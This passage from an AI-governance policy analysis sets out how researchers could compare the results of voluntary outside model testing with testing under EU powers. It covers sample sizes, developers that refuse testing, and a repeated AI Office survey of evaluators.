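To compare voluntary testing with testing under the EU's powers, the two evaluators would have to test the same version of a model at about the same time. Otherwise, the first evaluator would find the easy faults, the developer would fix them, and the second evaluator would seem less effective. If developers fixed 70% of the serious faults found under the voluntary agreements and 90% of those found under the EU's powers, researchers would need about 62 faults from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more in practice, because faults in the same model tend to have the same cause and be fixed by the same team.

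Researchers would learn little from the comparison about developers that refuse to work with CAISSI, because there would be no American test to compare. For those developers, researchers could count the frontier models released without any outside test and look at what the Commission found when it examined them. If the number of serious faults was no higher than in other models, refusal would be less worrying than supporters of compulsion think. If it was much higher, good access to willing developers would be a poor substitute for a law.

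The AI Office could repeat its August 2026 questions about outside evaluators a year later and compare the answers to see whether evaluators were getting more time and developers were acting on more of their advice. An improvement wouldn't prove the law was responsible, because the summer's incidents also gave developers a reason to change. The AI Office could publish the totals without naming companies or describing any fault.
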